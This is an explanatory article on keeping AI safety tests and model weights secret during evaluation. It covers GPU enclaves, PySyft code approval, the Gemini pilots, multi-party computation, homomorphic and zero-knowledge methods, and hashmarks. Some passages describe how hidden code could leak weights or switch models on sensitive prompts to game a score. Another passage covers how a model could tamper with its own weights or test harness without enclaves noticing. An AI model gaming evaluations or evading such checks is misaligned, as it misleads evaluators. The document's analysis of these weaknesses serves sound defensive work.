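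When a model runs on several GPUs, they also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and better software can't avoid that. Much of this traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt, so the overhead is greatest when responses are short. With eight B200s and prompts of about 1,000 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for responses of 256 tokens and 1.1% for responses of 2,048. A multiple-choice test would therefore slow down more than one that asks for essays.

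The under-5% figure is achievable, but the Gemini pilot may well have had a higher overhead, given what Wang and colleagues found on the same type of machine. The higher overhead would hardly matter to an evaluator. A test that normally takes an hour would take 63 minutes with a 5% loss of throughput, 73 minutes with 17.5% and 98 minutes with 39%. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than the computing does. A few percent would matter much more to a developer that wanted to serve all its customers from enclaves, as the last part of Attestable Audits requires.

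### How many GPUs one enclave can span

The Gemini pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fast model, on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The trillion-parameter model in the escrow example would need at least 25 such chips. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for multiple GPUs as a limit of the technology.

That is no longer true. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that combines eight Hopper GPUs in one enclave but leaves the data travelling between the GPUs unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links too. This feature arrived later than the chips, and Nvidia's release notes for driver version 580 list only single-GPU enclaves for Blackwell. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* then confirmed that enclaves with eight B200s worked with version 590, and Asad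 and Grunseid tested theirs with version 595.

Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have

8 × 183 = 1,464 gigabytes.

A trillion-parameter model would not fit at 2 bytes per parameter. At 1 byte per parameter, which is common for running large models, it would take 1,000 gigabytes and leave 464 for the model's working memory. Many frontier models would therefore probably each fit in one enclave. The largest model in any of the tests above had 397 billion parameters.

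Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. According to Nvidia, its enclave protection covers the entire rack, which should be enough for much larger models. Nvidia also says the chips are in full production. The measurements above do not cover this system, so its overhead in an enclave is not yet known.

Models spread over several servers are still a problem. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's enclave mode blocks this. The data has to be encrypted and pass through the processors at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 gigabytes per second for H100 enclaves, compared with 40 without them. A new standard, TDISP, would avoid this detour by letting GPUs and network cards join the enclave directly, but the processors, GPUs, network cards and drivers all have to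 support it. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many servers as the next step for double-blind evaluation.

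## Running code that neither side may fully read

An attestation report is useful only if the parties know what the attested program does. The two millionaires can read their program, which is a few lines long. Testing a language model takes far more code, and some of it may be secret. The developer's inference code can contain years of work on making the model fast and cheap to run. The evaluator's scoring code contains the rule that a developer could train its model to exploit.

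Suppose the evaluator with 1,000 secret questions lets the developer's inference code into the enclave without reading it. The code receives every question in plain text, because it has to pass them to the model. A few extra lines could send the questions to one of the developer's servers. The report would still show the expected hash, since the developer wrote those lines before anyone calculated the hash. The developer takes a similar risk with the evaluator's code, which could read the weights if it runs in the same program as the model.

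Such a leak could also be accidental. Many commercial programs send crash reports to their makers, and these reports may include the text the program was working on.

OpenMined's PySyft library manages the submission and approval of code. A companion library, syft-restrict, lets either party hide some of its code and checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an agreed list.

### How PySyft gets code approved

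OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* compares PySyft's main component, the Datasite, to a website. Visitors to a Datasite download only the answer to a question about its files, rather than the files themselves as they would from a website. To ask the question, they submit a program for the owner to approve. An evaluation has two owners, one with a model and one with a test, and both have to approve the program.

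Trask and colleagues describe the procedure for a test like our example. Once the parties agree to work together, one of them rents the enclave. Both then connect from an ordinary Python notebook and check the enclave's attestation report.

Next, each party can upload a mock version of its secret, which has the same format as the original but invented content. The developer's mock model might return a random sentence to any prompt, and the evaluator's mock test might be ten questions about the weather. Each side downloads the other's mock and tries its own code on it. Otherwise a trivial mistake, such as a misnamed column, might appear only during the real run, when nobody can look inside the enclave to find the cause. The parties can skip the mocks if they both use a standard format for prompts and responses.

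Each party then uploads its real code and its real secret, blacking out any lines it wants to hide. The enclave sends each party the other's code with the hidden lines missing, along with confirmation from syft-restrict that those lines call only permitted operations. Each party reads what it can and sends its approval. The enclave runs the code only once it has both approvals, then releases the result to the party or parties they chose in advance.

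In this order, the weights and questions are already in the enclave while people are still reading the code. Until both parties approve it, keeping them secret depends on PySyft blocking any code from running. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, the secrets entered the enclave only after approval, which seems safer.

PySyft also attaches policies to the code. According to OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, a guide to version 0.9, an input policy ties approved code to a particular dataset, so nobody can run it on a different one. An output policy can limit the number of runs. A developer could use both policies to approve one run on one version of its model.

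These policies do little to control what the results contain. The guide's example of a ten-run limit uses a function that returns its input unchanged. If the owner approved that function for real data, a single run would reveal the whole dataset. A rule that releases only totals or averages would prevent this, but version 0.9 did not include one, so users had to write their own or rely on a person reading the code.

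NIST's *CVE-2026-31220 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier. Those versions did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, and they ran approved code inside the server's own process without isolating it. A malicious program that a reviewer approved by mistake could therefore take over the server, which in an enclave test may hold both secrets. The Gemini pilot used a later version, 0.10.

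The people giving approval may not be programmers, either. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of an approval tool for enclaves, describes a simplified view that shows non-technical staff how a computation would affect their data. Companies probably need something like this, because lawyers and managers often have the final say. But a manager who approves a computation based on a simplified view is relying on whoever read the code.

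### Does an allow-list make hidden code safe?

Trask and colleagues defend redaction by arguing that every program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions, and that at some level the pieces are too ordinary to be anyone's secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. A model written with PyTorch or JAX, two open-source machine learning libraries, is a long series of calls to such pieces. The developer's secret is which pieces the model uses, in what order and with what numbers.

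Some functions in these libraries can use the network, but most only calculate. The evaluator can therefore let the developer hide its code if the enclave confirms that every hidden line calls only functions on an allow-list of operations that cannot send data out. The evaluator can hide its scoring method under the same rule.

If none of the operations can move data out of the enclave, no sequence of them can either. The evaluator does not have to understand the model to rely on this. But this guarantee holds only if the checker correctly identifies every operation the code will use, and if every operation on the list is harmless.

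Identifying the operations is difficult in Python. A program can assemble a function's name from fragments of text and look the function up while it runs, so a search of the code for forbidden names would miss it. A checker has to block such lookups too. RestrictedPython, an older tool for limiting what Python programs can do, removes the ordinary means of loading other modules. In an example in *restrictedpython 8.1* (2025), this stops a program from listing the computer's files. But new versions of Python can create new ways around such limits. When RestrictedPython's maintainers released a test version for Python 3.14, they warned that nobody had yet done a security audit.

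The contents of the list are another weak point. *safepyrun* (Howard, 2026) describes an allow-list tool that lets language models run Python code "safely(ish)". The tool blocks network access except inside functions that the user has explicitly marked as trusted. Any allow-list has a similar limit, because the checker does not examine what happens inside the listed functions. For years, for example, PyTorch's function for opening a saved model could run any code hidden in the file. A list long enough for a modern language model would need careful vetting, though the parties to later tests could reuse it.

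Neither tool is syft-restrict, and Trask and colleagues do not explain how syft-restrict performs its check. It may handle these problems well, but the parties would still have to inspect it along with the other software before the test.

Even a perfect allow-list leaves one exit open, which is the result itself. Suppose the evaluator's hidden scoring code can read the weights, and the true score is 612 out of 1,000. The code picks a weight, say 0.0371, divides it by 100,000 and adds it to the score:

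612 + 0.0371 / 100,000 = 612.000000371.

Addition and division would be on any allow-list, and the evaluator could recover the weight by subtracting 612. One weight is useless by itself, but the same trick could leak many weights through a long table of results. The developer can stop this particular trick by rounding the score to a whole number, using code that both parties can read. Giving the scoring code only the model's responses would be better still, because the code would then never have access to the weights.

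Trask and colleagues also write that their method lets the parties be confident of the evaluation's "privacy and veracity", but the argument about safe operations supports only the claim about privacy. Hidden code could detect a prompt about explosives and switch to a more cautious model, using only arithmetic and comparisons. This would leak no data, but the score would be misleading.

The most serious practical problem is the assumption that a developer's secrets disappear at the level of elementary operations. To make models run faster, engineers often merge many operations into a single routine written for a particular chip. This routine may itself be a trade secret, and no public library contains it. The developer could replace it with public operations that do the same calculation, but this can take a lot of work, and it proved to be too much work in the Gemini pilot.

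### The 2024 pilot with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried its approval procedure between two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a small experiment that used GPT-2, which OpenAI had made public in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

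Each organisation ran a Datasite on its own small cluster of servers. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100. Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation reports, though the parties could have chosen someone else. To connect the three systems, the organisations had to change their firewall rules, which companies are reluctant to do. OpenMined has since released software that avoids this by passing the files through services organisations already use. PyPI's *Syft-client* describes a version that works over Google Drive.

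A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the dataset. Staff at both organisations then read and signed all the code that would run. After they approved it, the secrets were sent to the enclave through an encrypted channel, the code ran, and the enclave sent the result to the researcher and shut down. Each party could also see a log of everything that happened in the project.

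Preparing and approving the computation, running it and delivering the results took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or

71 / 1,683 ≈ 4%.

People spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues concluded that speeding up the people mattered more than speeding up the computers. That is a fair reading for a test of this size, but five rows are too few to show how computing time would compare with approval time in a real evaluation. A test with thousands of questions could run for hours, while approval might take no longer than before.

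The 28 minutes also leave out most of the bureaucracy. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had planned to judge the burden on each organisation by how long it took to collect the necessary approvals, but the time they report covers only the call, not the earlier work of setting up the servers and getting permission to take part. Lawyers and security staff would have had much more to worry about with a real model and a confidential test.

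Both parties in the pilot could read everything, so it did not deal with secret code. The researcher could also see GPT-2's complete architecture. This was harmless because the architecture was already public, but a developer would object to revealing a new model's architecture. The participants complained that the process had exposed them to a great deal of technical detail. They wanted a simple sign that the system was secure, like the padlock that web browsers show next to an address.

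OpenMined later said that the pilot had produced useful feedback but had not reached the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect assets that were actually secret.

### The 2026 pilots with Gemini

Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that two outside evaluators had done this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. Google and OpenMined call the model "frontier-class", which is generous, since it was the smallest in its family and more than a year old by then. Its small size made the pilot much easier because the whole model fitted on one GPU.

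The enclave ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100. Google sent the encrypted weights into it. Google's own model server, which takes prompts and returns responses, ran inside the enclave. It received requests through Unix domain sockets, which only connect programs on the same computer. The server therefore did not need a network connection, but Trask and colleagues do not say whether the enclave prevented it from opening one.

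AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, so no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff had helped MLCommons decide which hazards to include and what counts as a violation. The companies that wrote the prompts worked under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely even among the experts who had written the criteria.

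Trask and colleagues call the benchmark AILuminate 1.0 in one place and refer to the criteria for version 1.4 in another. AVERI may have judged responses to the version 1.0 prompts by the version 1.4 criteria, or one of the version numbers may be a mistake.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff judge them. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate responses with a group of AI models that it has tuned for grading. AVERI's results may therefore not be comparable with the grades that MLCommons has published for other models, unless somebody measures how often the staff and the grading models agree.

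The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second test on the same Gemini model, using its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context. Such a test needs local knowledge that a developer may not have, and the test would be hard to replace if it leaked. Trask and colleagues give no further details about the prompts or how the institute graded the responses.

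They also give no scores, prompt counts or running times for either test. The only figure for speed is Nvidia's estimate of the enclave's overhead. Their paper therefore doesn't show how safely Gemini behaved, whether the tests were large enough to measure this, or whether approval was faster or slower than the 28 minutes in 2024. AVERI published a separate pilot report by Carly Tryens on the day of Google's announcement, according to MINT Research.

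The pilots are still a clear advance on 2024. Two evaluators were willing to put unused prompts into the system, and Google was willing to put in a commercial model. The nearest precedent Trask and colleagues mention is MedPerf, which has tested encrypted models for medical images in the same type of Google enclave. Other developers and evaluators can now rent similar equipment. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced that Google's support for H100s in these enclaves was generally available.

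### What AVERI had to take on trust

Isaac and colleagues write that Google can "cryptographically verify" that the model and the test both remain private. Trask and colleagues also promise cryptographic guarantees, but near the end of their paper they list several ways the pilot differed from their design.

| | Design | AVERI's test of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Secret code | The parties can read all of it except lines that syft-restrict has checked | Nobody outside Google could inspect some of the code, and syft-restrict could not check it |
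| Software builds | Anyone can rebuild every layer above the chip's firmware and compare the hashes | Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds |
| Attestation | Each party checks the report without relying on a central service | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| Results | The enclave sends the evaluator aggregate metrics | AVERI received the responses and graded them |

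The first gap matters most. To use the allow-list, Google would have had to run Gemini entirely on layers from open-source libraries, and the project's engineers decided that this was too much work. Some proprietary code therefore entered the enclave, and AVERI could not read it or limit what it called. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

That code was inside the enclave with AVERI's prompts. If it could open a network connection, it could have sent them to Google, and the attestation report would still have looked normal. Memory encryption would not have helped, because it protects against access from outside the enclave. For this part of the system, AVERI relied on Google's honesty and competence, as it would with an ordinary API.

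The arrangement still protected the prompts considerably better than an ordinary API would have. On a developer's own servers, prompts can leak through routine logs or a curious employee. In an enclave, a log saved only in protected memory disappears when the enclave shuts down, and Google's staff cannot simply look inside. The hidden code could have leaked the prompts only if it contained a way to send them out before the test began, since Google could hardly have added one afterwards. There is no sign that the code sent prompts out, and Google would have risked a serious scandal to obtain prompts for a small, old model.

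Google was also the cloud provider and the verifier, so it had more opportunities to cheat than a developer renting a machine from another company would have.

AVERI graded the responses outside the enclave (last row of the table), so it did not have to submit scoring code, and Google did not have to decide how much of that code could stay secret. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how well the procedure protects a secret scoring program. Grading outside the enclave also means that the enclave's report cannot confirm the score. At most, the report can show which software produced the responses.

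Trask and colleagues suggest also using enclaves to test highly advanced models. They speculate that if a model tried to tamper with its own weights or the program testing it, the enclave's hash would change and the machine would stop at once. This seems too hopeful, because the chip records the hashes as the software loads, so a model that altered a running program would not change them. The system would need something else to keep checking the software during the test.

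The pilot has had little outside scrutiny. AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute all have staff among the paper's authors, as do Google and OpenMined, and Google is one of OpenMined's early funders. The authors deserve credit for disclosing the gaps, but an independent security team with access to the hidden code could tell other evaluators much more about whether to accept the same terms.

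### Other ways to handle secret code

For each test, the parties could hire an outside team to read the hidden code under a confidentiality agreement, build the program and give both sides its hash. They would again have to trust a third party, but that team would never receive the weights or the questions, so the developer would risk less than with full escrow. The team would have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed its code, and even a careful reader can miss a leak hidden by a skilled programmer.

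Alternatively, the enclave can confine the whole program, whatever it contains. The Attestable Audits prototype runs each side's code in a sandbox inside the enclave. If the sandbox blocks access to the network and the disk, the developer can keep its custom routines instead of rewriting them for an allow-list. The evaluator has to trust the sandbox, but it can be public software that both parties inspect. For a model like Gemini, this looks more practical than redaction, although code that needs direct access to a GPU is harder to confine.

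A developer could also avoid the problem by running its model on public code. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried this with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The test ran on eight H200 GPUs in an enclave from Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services. As McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, explain, the setup used vLLM, a public program for running language models, with vllm-lens, a public add-on from the UK's AI Security Institute. (Both of them write for Tinfoil.)

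Vllm-lens copies a running model's internal activity, which can reveal problems that its responses do not. This gives the evaluator's code much deeper access than AVERI needed, so the developer has more reason to worry about what leaves the enclave. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors the data an evaluator can export, rather than relying only on code review.

The vllm-lens add-on makes the model much slower. vLLM normally records the instructions for generating a token and replays them together, but vllm-lens can copy data between steps only if the processor sends the instructions individually. McCann-Sayles and Verma report Pour Demain's measurements of how long the same job took in each mode.

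| How the model ran | No enclave | Enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Individual instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Individual instructions with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1, the enclave added 6.7% to the running time with recorded instructions and 33.4% with vllm-lens. As with the B200, each message between the processor and the GPU takes longer in an enclave, and individual instructions need many more messages. But most of the extra time in the table comes from sending the instructions individually, not from encryption. Even without an enclave, sending them individually made the job about 3.6 times as long (1.589 / 0.445). With the enclave and vllm-lens, the job took 4.9 times as long as the fastest setup (2.168 / 0.445).

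An evaluator could accept that slowdown, because a test that normally takes two hours would finish in ten. A developer that replaced its custom routines with public ones might face a slowdown too, although these measurements do not show how large. The developer would also have to adapt its model to the public software and confirm that the responses stayed the same. GLM-5.1 already ran on vLLM, so Pour Demain did not have to do the work that stopped the engineers on the Gemini pilot.

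## Cryptographic methods that need no trusted hardware

An enclave keeps the questions and the weights secret only if the chip works as its maker promises. Secure multi-party computation doesn't rely on such a chip. Each party keeps its input to itself, and the parties compute a joint result by exchanging numbers that look random. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines it as a method in which no party learns anything about the others' inputs beyond what the output itself reveals.

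Andrew Yao introduced the idea in 1982 with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to find out who is richer without revealing their balances. With an enclave, both would send their balances to a chip. Yao showed that they could find the answer just by exchanging messages. Within a few years, researchers had extended the result to any computation, which includes running a language model on a secret test.

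### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Running a language model mostly involves multiplying weights by numbers that represent the prompt and adding up the results. Suppose the developer has a weight of 7 and the evaluator has a prompt number of 5. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every result, so 107 counts as 7.

The developer splits its weight into two random shares, 62 and 45, which add up to 107. It keeps 62 and sends 45 to the evaluator. The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from this, because every number was equally likely to be sent, whatever the weight. The evaluator splits its 5 into 81 and 24, sends 81 to the developer and keeps 24.

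To add the two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. The developer gets 62 + 81 = 143, which counts as 43, and the evaluator gets 45 + 24 = 69. These add up to 112, which counts as 12, the correct sum. The parties leave intermediate results like this one in shares and reveal only the final output, because if they revealed the sum, the evaluator could subtract its own 5 and learn the weight.

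Multiplication is harder because each party would need to multiply some of its shares by shares the other holds. The usual solution is a Beaver triple: two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. Neither party knows these numbers, but both hold a share of each.

| | Value | Developer's share | Evaluator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Prompt number | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| a | 30 | 12 | 18 |
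| b | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| c = a × b | 20 | 71 | 49 |

Using their shares, the parties calculate and reveal two differences, d = 7 − 30, which counts as 77, and e = 5 − 64, which counts as 41. Both look random because a and b are random. Since the weight is a + d and the prompt number is b + e, their product is

(a + d)(b + e) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

Both parties know d and e, so each can calculate its own share of the product. Only the developer adds the last term:

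developer: 71 + 77 × 50 + 41 × 12 + 77 × 41 = 7,570, which counts as 70

evaluator: 49 + 77 × 14 + 41 × 18 = 1,865, which counts as 65

The shares add up to 135, which counts as 35, or 7 × 5.

The parties need fresh random numbers each time because, as Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS*, using one random number to hide two secrets would reveal the difference between the secrets. The parties can create the triples themselves with slower cryptography, or get them from a dealer. The dealer never sees the weights or the questions, but if it told the developer that b was 64, the developer could add e and recover the evaluator's 5. Using a dealer therefore requires a small part of the trust that escrow does.

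### Why language models make this expensive

Between the multiplications, a language model applies non-linear functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the two-digit system, the numbers from 50 to 99 can stand for negatives, so 95 means −5. A party that holds the share 62 cannot tell whether the hidden number is negative, because that depends on the other share. To find out without revealing the number, the parties have to run a separate procedure that needs several rounds of messages or large keys prepared in advance. Even rounding a product requires such a procedure.

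Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use cryptography to run models privately. They explain that matrix multiplication takes most of the time in an ordinary model, but non-linear functions use most of the resources under encryption. Designers therefore approximated the model's functions in 40 of the 62 systems and modified the model itself in 14. Only 7 systems ran the model exactly. An evaluator would have to check that such changes had not altered the score.

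### What TRUCE measured

Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, built the TRUCE platform for private benchmarks. It offers five arrangements, depending on whom the parties trust. The evaluator can trust the developer and use its API, the developer can trust the evaluator to run the model, or both can trust a third party. If they trust nobody, they can use an enclave or EzPC, Microsoft's software for secure multi-party computation.

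The researchers timed the last three arrangements on public models and benchmarks, using Nvidia H100s. The data column below shows their total for each benchmark divided by its number of samples.

| Model and benchmark | Third party | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Data exchanged per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, SST2 | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.3 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.2 s | 15.1 GB |
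| Llama-2-7B, LAMBADA | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.3 s | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 GB |

For Llama-2-7B, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while multi-party computation took 232 times as long. At these speeds, running all 5,153 LAMBADA samples would take under five minutes with a third party. Multi-party computation would take almost 18 hours and exchange 199 terabytes of data.

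Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", which is fair for LAMBADA, where the model only has to supply the last word of a passage. For a long response, the parties would have to repeat most of the work for every token. Their two machines were also connected at 24 gigabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second, sending 38.6 gigabytes would take about five minutes.

EzPC also requires both parties to know the model's architecture, which a developer may want to hide. Its fastest versions assume that both parties follow the protocol, as do 55 of the 62 systems in Das and colleagues' review. This is slightly awkward when the evaluator wants secrecy so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer's good behaviour. But a developer would have to rewrite the protocol to violate this assumption, whereas it can log API traffic by accident.

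### How far this is from a frontier model

The largest model run under full cryptographic protection by July 2026 had 13 billion parameters, according to Das and colleagues. SIGMA, the program that TRUCE used for its measurements, ran a model of that size in 2024. A later system, FLUTE, ran a model with 70 billion parameters but encrypted only part of the computation.

Das and colleagues also projected what larger models would cost. The table gives the time and the data exchanged for each token.

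| System | 7–13 billion parameters (measured) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a dealer | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
| PUMA, three parties | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |

Without encryption, a model with 70 billion parameters produces a token in tens of milliseconds. If each of the evaluator's 1,000 questions took 300 tokens, SIGMA would need

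1,000 × 300 × 115 s ≈ 400 days

to run them one after another. A trillion-parameter model would take longer still.

SIGMA's times also leave out the preparation, in which the dealer has to supply 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys per query for the smaller models and about 1.4 terabytes for one with 70 billion parameters. Sending that much takes 20 minutes even on a fast local network, much longer than the computation. Ma and colleagues have since made the method 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast and the keys 20% to 24% smaller, in tests on BERT and GPT-style models. Even so, the gap is still a factor of thousands.

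These figures are more useful for judging scale than for ranking the systems. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable.

Schemes that shuffle the model's numbers instead of encrypting them need less computation but have a poor security record, and attackers have recovered weights from some of them. Another approach is to pair a trusted GPU with untrusted helpers. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MOSAIC that hides both the prompt and the model from the helpers. However, the trusted GPU would probably be in an enclave, so MOSAIC can make an enclave faster but can't replace it.

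### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts its prompt and the developer runs the model on the encrypted version. The model's weights stay unencrypted on the developer's computers. The developer sends back an encrypted response that only the evaluator can read.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The evaluator picks a secret key, 101, and hides its number 5 by adding a random multiple of the key:

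5 + 83 × 101 = 8,388.

The developer multiplies 8,388 by its weight, 7, and returns 58,716. The evaluator divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 35. The developer has multiplied 7 by 5 without seeing the 5. In this toy version, the evaluator could easily work out the weight by dividing 58,716 by 8,388, but in a real test it would receive only the model's final response.

Real schemes also add a small random error to every encrypted number, because a few numbers hidden as above would reveal the key. The errors grow with each multiplication and would eventually make the answer wrong, so the computer has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. These schemes can only add and multiply, so designers have to approximate the non-linear functions.

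*Cerium* (2025) reports one of the fastest results. The system ran Llama-3-8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, which required 5,890 bootstraps. The first token of the response took 241 seconds on one Nvidia B200 and 43 seconds on eight. Without encryption, it took 0.02 seconds on one GPU, so even the encrypted run on eight GPUs was about 2,000 times slower.

An older system, NEXUS, brings the time down to 52 seconds per token by processing 32 queries together, but Das and colleagues estimate about 28 minutes for a single query. An evaluator with 1,000 questions could use such batches. The software is also becoming easier to get, as Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) released THEMIS, an open-source system that runs the same Llama model under encryption on a single H100.

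Homomorphic encryption needs no dealer and takes far fewer rounds of messages than multi-party computation. But the evaluator can't tell from an encrypted response whether the developer ran the right model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model it ran. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash, which ties it to one model. After running the test, the developer expresses the computation as a set of equations that hold only if every step was correct. The proof lets others check the equations much faster than they could run the model, without learning the weights.

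*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that models with private weights achieved their scores on public test data. The system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also covers the training data. The developer publishes hashes of its data and weights, and a user sends the developer a function to run on them. An evaluator could use this to have the developer count how many test questions appear in the training data. But the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture, and the evaluator would have to reveal the questions to the developer, because the function would contain them.

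Both systems therefore protect the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's. The developer produces the proof, so it has to see the test.

These proofs have become much faster to produce, but producing one still takes far longer than running the model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to Merbaum and colleagues, proving one new token from a 400-billion-parameter model after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. *Sable* (2026) compares FlashProve with zkLLM, a system from 2024, and finds that the proving time per parameter and token has fallen from 30.2 to 0.56 trillionths of a second,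 partly because of newer chips.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove the behaviour of a version of the model converted to whole numbers, which can differ from the one that customers use. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real computation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is wrong, ten samples would catch a single cheating attempt 99.9% of the time. For proofs that anyone can check, Song uses three kinds of samples, with 105 of each, because a cheating developer could retry many times. At the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the work on every response and still pass. Song chose these settings because the most likely frauds, such as substituting a cheaper model, make nearly all of the work wrong.

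Such proofs would let an evaluator running an ordinary API test confirm that the model answering its 1,000 questions was the one on sale, but they would not hide the questions.

Keeping the test and the model secret while also proving the score requires combining methods. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the evaluator commit to its test in advance, then prove in zero knowledge that it used the same test in the multi-party computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) instead adds a check on the model to a private computation. One version, using SIGMA, was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method of the time on a single pass of Llama-2-7B. That comparison predates FlashProve, and the check gives weaker guarantees than a zero-knowledge proof.

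### Publishing hashes of the test or the answers

An evaluator can prove, with almost no effort, that it didn't change a secret test after reading the responses by publishing the test's hash beforehand. The evaluator puts the 1,000 questions, the answers and the scoring rule in one file, adds a long random number so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents, and publishes the file's hash. When it later retires the test and releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The hash doesn't hide the questions from a developer that receives them through an API, and it doesn't prove that the evaluator used that file.

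*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a test's questions with only hashes of the answers. A public test on biological weapons, for example, would be dangerous with its answer key attached. Experts write questions and send an organiser the hashes of their answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers too. The organiser keeps the questions on which the hashes agree, and publishes them with the hashes. Developers can then test their own models by hashing each response and checking whether it matches the published hash.

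Each answer must have one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, because changing a single letter changes the whole hash. Answers also have to be hard to guess. If the answer is yes or no, an attacker can hash both words and see which one matches.

Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash. With the settings he suggests, one processor core takes about a minute per guess. Trying a list of 100,000 chemicals would then take

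100,000 minutes ≈ 69 days

on one core, but only 100 minutes on 1,000 cores. Bricman also mixes the question into the hash, so an attacker has to start again for each question.

A language model can speed up the attack by ranking the most likely answers first. If the right one is among its first 100 guesses, one core will find it in under two hours. Bricman replies that such a model arguably contained part of the answer already. That is true, but the attack is still a concern when the questions are about weapons. Hashmarks also do little to prevent contamination, because the questions are public and a developer can hire experts to answer them.

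### Choosing a method

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that must rely on cryptography alone, checks on samples for heavy, continuous use, and enclaves when the parties trust the hardware. Enclaves are currently the only practical way to keep both a test and a frontier model secret without a trusted agent.

| Method | Hides the test from the developer | Hides the weights from the evaluator | Main assumption | Cost |
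|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with zero data retention | No | Yes | The developer keeps its promise | Almost nothing |
| Escrow | Yes | Yes | The agent is honest and secure | An agent with enough suitable chips |
| GPU enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip and the code inside are sound | Usually less than 20% of throughput |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Yes, but not the architecture | Both follow the protocol, and any dealer is independent | 12–38 s per token at 7–13 billion parameters |
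| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | The developer runs the right model | 43 s for the first token at 8 billion parameters, on eight GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | The cryptography is sound | 70–95 times the ordinary computation |
| Published hash of the test | Only until the test runs | Not applicable | The evaluator used the file it hashed | Almost nothing |
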